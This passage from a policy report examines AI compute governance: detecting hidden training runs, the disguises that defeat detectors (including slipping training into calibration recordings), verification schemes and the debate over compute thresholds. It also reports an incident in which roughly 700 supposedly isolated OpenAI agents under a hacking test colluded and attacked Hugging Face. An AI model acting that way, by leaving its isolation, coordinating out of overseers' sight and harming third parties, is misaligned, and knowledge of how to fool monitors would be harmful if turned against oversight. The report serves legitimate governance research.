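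An operator can misread these signs. A climate simulation may also use many linked chips for weeks, and any load with a regular cycle can look like training. Even correctly identifying training may reveal little at a company like Meta, because many of the systems that rank posts and advertisements are now large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. An operator can also mistake training for inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program or person scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights based on the scores. Producing the answers is inference, so a long stretch of this training can look like a chatbot responding to users.

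Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that sorted AI jobs into ten model types with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, since researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software and few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high. If an operator checked 1,000 harmless jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would report 50 innocent customers to the government.

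### Tests from 2026

Researchers have since tested detectors against operators who try to hide training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia's chips that record power and other activity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether the current matched earlier recordings of work the operator had declared. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a power meter for a whole data center.

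| Test | Result without special disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: counters on nine types of GPU | About 98% accuracy | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson: current compared with recordings | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9%, if the recordings are sound |
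| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated site power | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

The disguise that was hardest to detect with the first two tests was training only a small set of added weights, with long stretches of inference between updates. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra test checks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights. Their four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

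Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding from a site meter could take even more computing. The only one of their eight disguises that worked well was to vary the work in each step by an extreme amount. In small-scale training, this took 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If the same were true of a large run, a developer who could train openly with 100,000 chips would need between 193,000 and 367,000 to finish secretly in the same time, and would also have to hide those chips.

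False alarms matter as much as missed training. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but the two newer studies by Kimpson provide some. The simulated site meter raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day at every site. Combining the readings over a day reduced the rate to 0.1%, so an agency watching 500 data centers would have one false alarm every two days, few enough to investigate. Kimpson's probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, which would be far too many if inspectors attached probes to thousands of chips.

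Inspectors who compare a chip's current with recordings don't have to predict every disguise, but they have to make the recordings on the operator's own machines. In Kimpson's test, an operator could defeat the check by slipping 90 seconds of training into the roughly half an hour of recordings that inspectors used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed training that ran alongside inference, and raised no alarm on legitimate work. It still recognized undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training run would have thought it was working.

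These results are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they hold in a real data center with thousands of chips. Each probe study used a single H200 chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. The site-level results come from simulated power data. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who studies it and then adjusts the disguise, as a company with billions of dollars at stake presumably would.

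### Shavit's proposal

Even a perfect detector of training would not show how large a run was, what data the developer used or whether the model had passed its safety tests. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such facts without giving inspectors the developer's secrets. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records a short digital fingerprint of it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load false weights just before each copy.
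2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with its settings, the order of the training data and the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer has to supply a training record that accounts for each one.
4. In a data center that both sides trust, a computer repeats short parts of the recorded training and checks that they lead to roughly the same weights. It then tests whether the run broke any rules, and the inspectors see only the result.

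The fingerprint matters because a developer can't easily invent a different training history that ends with exactly the same weights. Repeating only parts of the run takes less computing power than repeating all of it.

Shavit did not claim that the system was ready. Researchers had already found ways to forge the training records used in similar schemes, and a developer hiding an illegal run might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chip will save. This is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training. Chips used for other work, such as climate modeling, would also need exemptions until someone finds a reliable way to tell that work from training.

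### How many chips to inspect

Random inspection makes the scheme affordable, for the same reason as in CNAS's proposal for exported chips. If 1% of the chips were used in a forbidden run, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million.

A sampled chip also has to contain evidence. Shavit's example assumes each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips in a month-long run would save nothing. This lowers the chance of success from 95% to about 94%.

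Fleet size matters much more if the forbidden run has a fixed size. About 4,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at full speed. To have a 90% chance of catching that run within a month of its end, inspectors would need about 60 checks a year in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, but about 6,000 in a fleet of 10 million.

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors can select only chips that are on the list, so the packaging and sales records that could reveal chips missing from it are as important as the inspections.

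### Which methods are ready

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, most proposed ways of verifying AI work still need years of research, but inspectors with physical access to a site can often do without the missing technology. The table shows the state of the main methods and what changes if the company that runs the chips also develops the models.

| Method | State in late 2026 | If the operator is also the developer |
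|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | In everyday use | The company keeps records on itself |
| Activity counters on the chip | Present in current Nvidia chips | The company controls the software that reads them |
| Current probe on a chip | Laboratory tests on one GPU | Still independent if inspectors control the probe |
| Power meter for a site | Tested in simulation | Still independent if inspectors control the meter |
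| Saved weights and training records | A design with unsolved problems | The company may also write the chip's built-in software |
| Meter built into the chip | No working prototype | The company may also design the meter |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data center that both sides trust | The company has to provide its own code and data |

An integrated firm knows far more about how its chips are used than a cloud company knows about a customer's job. Cloud companies design their services so that they can't normally see a customer's code or data, while Google can look up exactly what its own engineers are training. But an integrated firm may not report its use honestly. Rahman and Tajdari's counters could help a cloud company catch a dishonest customer, but a dishonest operator could replay old readings from permitted work.

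The same problem affects oversight of models already in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 use technology that companies already sell or run. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

One promising alternative is to limit what the chips can do, so that inspectors need to know less about how they are used. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible with minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would need access to the site to make sure nobody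 added a faster cable. Companies would also lose the freedom to move chips between inference and training, which is valuable when their needs change from month to month.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes several layers of checks, some on the chip, some outside it and some that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. Using several layers makes sense because the methods fail for different reasons. Forging a training record would not change a power meter's readings, and an employee may know about a secret project that neither the record nor the meter would reveal.

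### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, about a week after the break-in, that its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

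OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published detailed accounts on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The public therefore first heard about the attack from the victim, and learned most of the details six weeks later from the developer and the investigators it had given access. A power meter would probably not have helped, since it might have shown that the chips were running models, as OpenAI intended. Records of the agents' messages and network connections, which were on the developer's systems, were much more useful.

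### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who already work at a company could see such records sooner. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House accord, which includes a promise of an external auditor. Neither the pledges nor the accord is legally binding, so a company can restrict what its evaluators or auditors see without breaking any law.

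If the evaluators only receive finished models to test, they will learn what those models can do but little about how the company uses its chips. To check chip use, they would need the internal schedule that assigns chips to jobs, and they would have to compare its total with the company's bills and power use. If a job is missing from the schedule, this comparison should reveal chips that the company pays for but apparently leaves idle.

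Officials could check part of this with the cloud companies that supply Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators with the same access would be more useful at Google and Meta, which mostly use their own chips.

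## Whether large chip stocks still mark the most capable AI

A government can find the most capable AI by watching the largest chip owners and the developers who rent from them only if such AI still needs a great deal of computing power. The compute thresholds in European and American law are based on the same assumption about single training runs, and researchers disagree about how far it is true.

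### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She shows that small models have often outperformed much larger ones, and credits better data and training techniques for this. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM at 4.5% of its size. She adds that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that models trained with far less compute than either figure already cause harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data.

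Her examples compare the size of models, which only partly determines training compute. A model with a tenth of the weights takes as much computing if it trains on ten times as much text. But better data and techniques reduce the computing needed, so her broader point holds.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine. Test results should then determine what the developer has to do. Tests are a better guide to risk, but are harder to carry out and require a finished model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

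This reply is convincing for a duty to notify, where a mistake places little burden on a developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about registration, and argues that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The reply is weaker for models below the threshold. Later tests can clear a harmless model above it, but nobody will run them on a dangerous model below it.

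More recent work has not settled the matter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of agreement among researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what officials can measure. Ansari considers them useful for initial screening but says training compute no longer determines the capability of leading models.

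GPT-5 probably took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ in California's law. If the estimate is right, an official who relied on California's threshold could have missed GPT-5. Tracking the companies that use the most computing power would still have put OpenAI near the top of the official's list.

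A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Hooker suggests a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model as dangerous as last year's best could escape scrutiny just because others had moved ahead. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the models it catches are harmless as a reason to raise it.

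### How fast the computing needed for a capability falls

The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the common estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. It starts from a formula for a model's prediction error:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large both became. The other letters are constants. To account for better methods, the paper counts each weight and each piece of data for more every year, as if the model and its data had grown. It fits the formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

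Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test results instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and assumed that a model's capability is

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on *k*, and the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50.

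MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the lead author on the institute's draft treaty, looks at how quickly other developers catch up. For each level on a benchmark index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any before them. The computing needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of almost 60 on a weighted average. The draft treaty had used a factor of three.

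Some of these lines rest on only two or three models, and they range from a factor of 2 to almost 30,000. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, but still forecast that the computing needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The author forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

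The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The factor of three leaves out everything after pre-training, although Heim and Koessler cite evidence that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The catch-up figures also include distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. Such figures usually leave out the computing used to train the larger model. Newer models may also do well on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those tests.

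At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress by a factor of only 1.6 a year when data and model size stay the same. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, and some from methods that work best at large scale. In one experiment, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, small clusters gain less from new methods than large clusters do. Ho's best guess for overall progress is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

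### A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this formula to the central estimates. The last column assumes H100s running at full speed, and today's figure in that column would be about 13,000.

| Yearly factor | FLOP needed in two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | H100s needed in two years for a 90-day run |
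|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1,400 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months | 360 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months | 130 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months | 50 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months | 4 |

At a factor of three, a developer who matched the results of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in two years would still use just enough compute to exceed the EU's threshold. At a factor of six, the developer would be well below it. Satellites would probably miss a site with either 1,400 or 360 H100s. The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, because the factor of 60 comes from a short period and partly from copying larger models.

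Customer checks can fail in the same way. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required these checks only for customers renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or monitor more over time. It also warns that AI could speed up these efficiency gains by taking over some of the research behind them.

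### First appearance and later spread

The leading developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements, and the training compute of the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency triples each year, a leader's effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, while that of a developer with a fixed number of chips only triples, so the smaller developer falls further behind.

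Training runs may not keep growing that fast. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training also becomes three to six times as efficient each year, the chips sold in one year could complete 7.5 to 15 times as many training runs that reach a given capability as those sold the year before.

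Many users will not need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' weights. From January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

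Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although companies that host open models badly may have made them look worse in private tests. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. According to Interconnects, such comparisons use simple test setups, without the software tools that the models learned to use in training.

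The leading open model in the cyber comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Chinese companies together openly held only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American agency that monitored the five hyperscalers and their largest tenants could therefore see a new capability appear at OpenAI but have no warning of the open model that made something similar available to everyone.

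### Training across many sites

In DiLoCo, a family of methods for distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. One of the largest recent demonstrations is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, about seven times as many as INTELLECT-1. Rahman reports that its machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections did little to slow them down. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, can mix different kinds of chips and tolerate the failure of some of them.

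The largest plans for linking data centers have not yet been carried out. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. A hyperscaler could do this to get around local power shortages, but a regulator who added up the company's chips would still see its full capacity.

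Distributed training is a bigger problem when the owner is unknown. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed existing thresholds with unregistered clusters, though training becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows. Rahman proposes remedies that include chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

### Computing spent when a model runs

A trained model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at the same problem. The existing thresholds don't account for this. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train into a model that answers at once may take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing per answer.

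*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from the benchmark organization ARC Prize in which results kept improving as run-time computing increased 10,000-fold. According to the essay, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of a 100,000-fold increase without further research. A law could count run-time computing too, but whether a model exceeded the limit would then depend on how each customer used it. The essay suggests adding a second, lower training threshold for some systems instead.

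Using more computing at run time makes training thresholds less effective but chip stocks more important. If a model runs on 30 chips and normally takes one minute to answer, an answer that used 10,000 times as much computing would take the same chips about a week. A company with 300,000 chips could in principle produce that answer in a minute if the work divided perfectly. Epoch AI reported in its June newsletter that demand for run-time computing seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so the companies with the most chips can do work that others have to wait to do.

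That advantage shrinks over time for any particular task. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. A small company may be able to afford a task in a year or two that only a large company can afford today.

### How much warning the largest owners can give

Watching the largest owners and their tenants is most useful for capabilities that are new. How long it remains useful depends on how others get them. If a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to train its own model, and the leader has *R* times as much, the developer reaches the leader's current level after about

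*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*) years.

At the end of 2025, *R* was about 170 for OpenAI and an owner of 10,000 H100s. If both spent the same share of their computing power on one training run, the owner would need 4.7 years to catch up at a yearly factor of three, 2.9 years at six and 1.9 years at 16. The owner would catch up sooner if it bought more chips.

If somebody publishes a comparable open model, the delay is closer to four to eight months. Anyone with a few dozen chips can then run it, so watching the large owners will no longer show who has the capability, only who can run it at the largest scale. The delay starts when the leading model is released, so a regulator who learned about that model during training or internal use would have longer to prepare.
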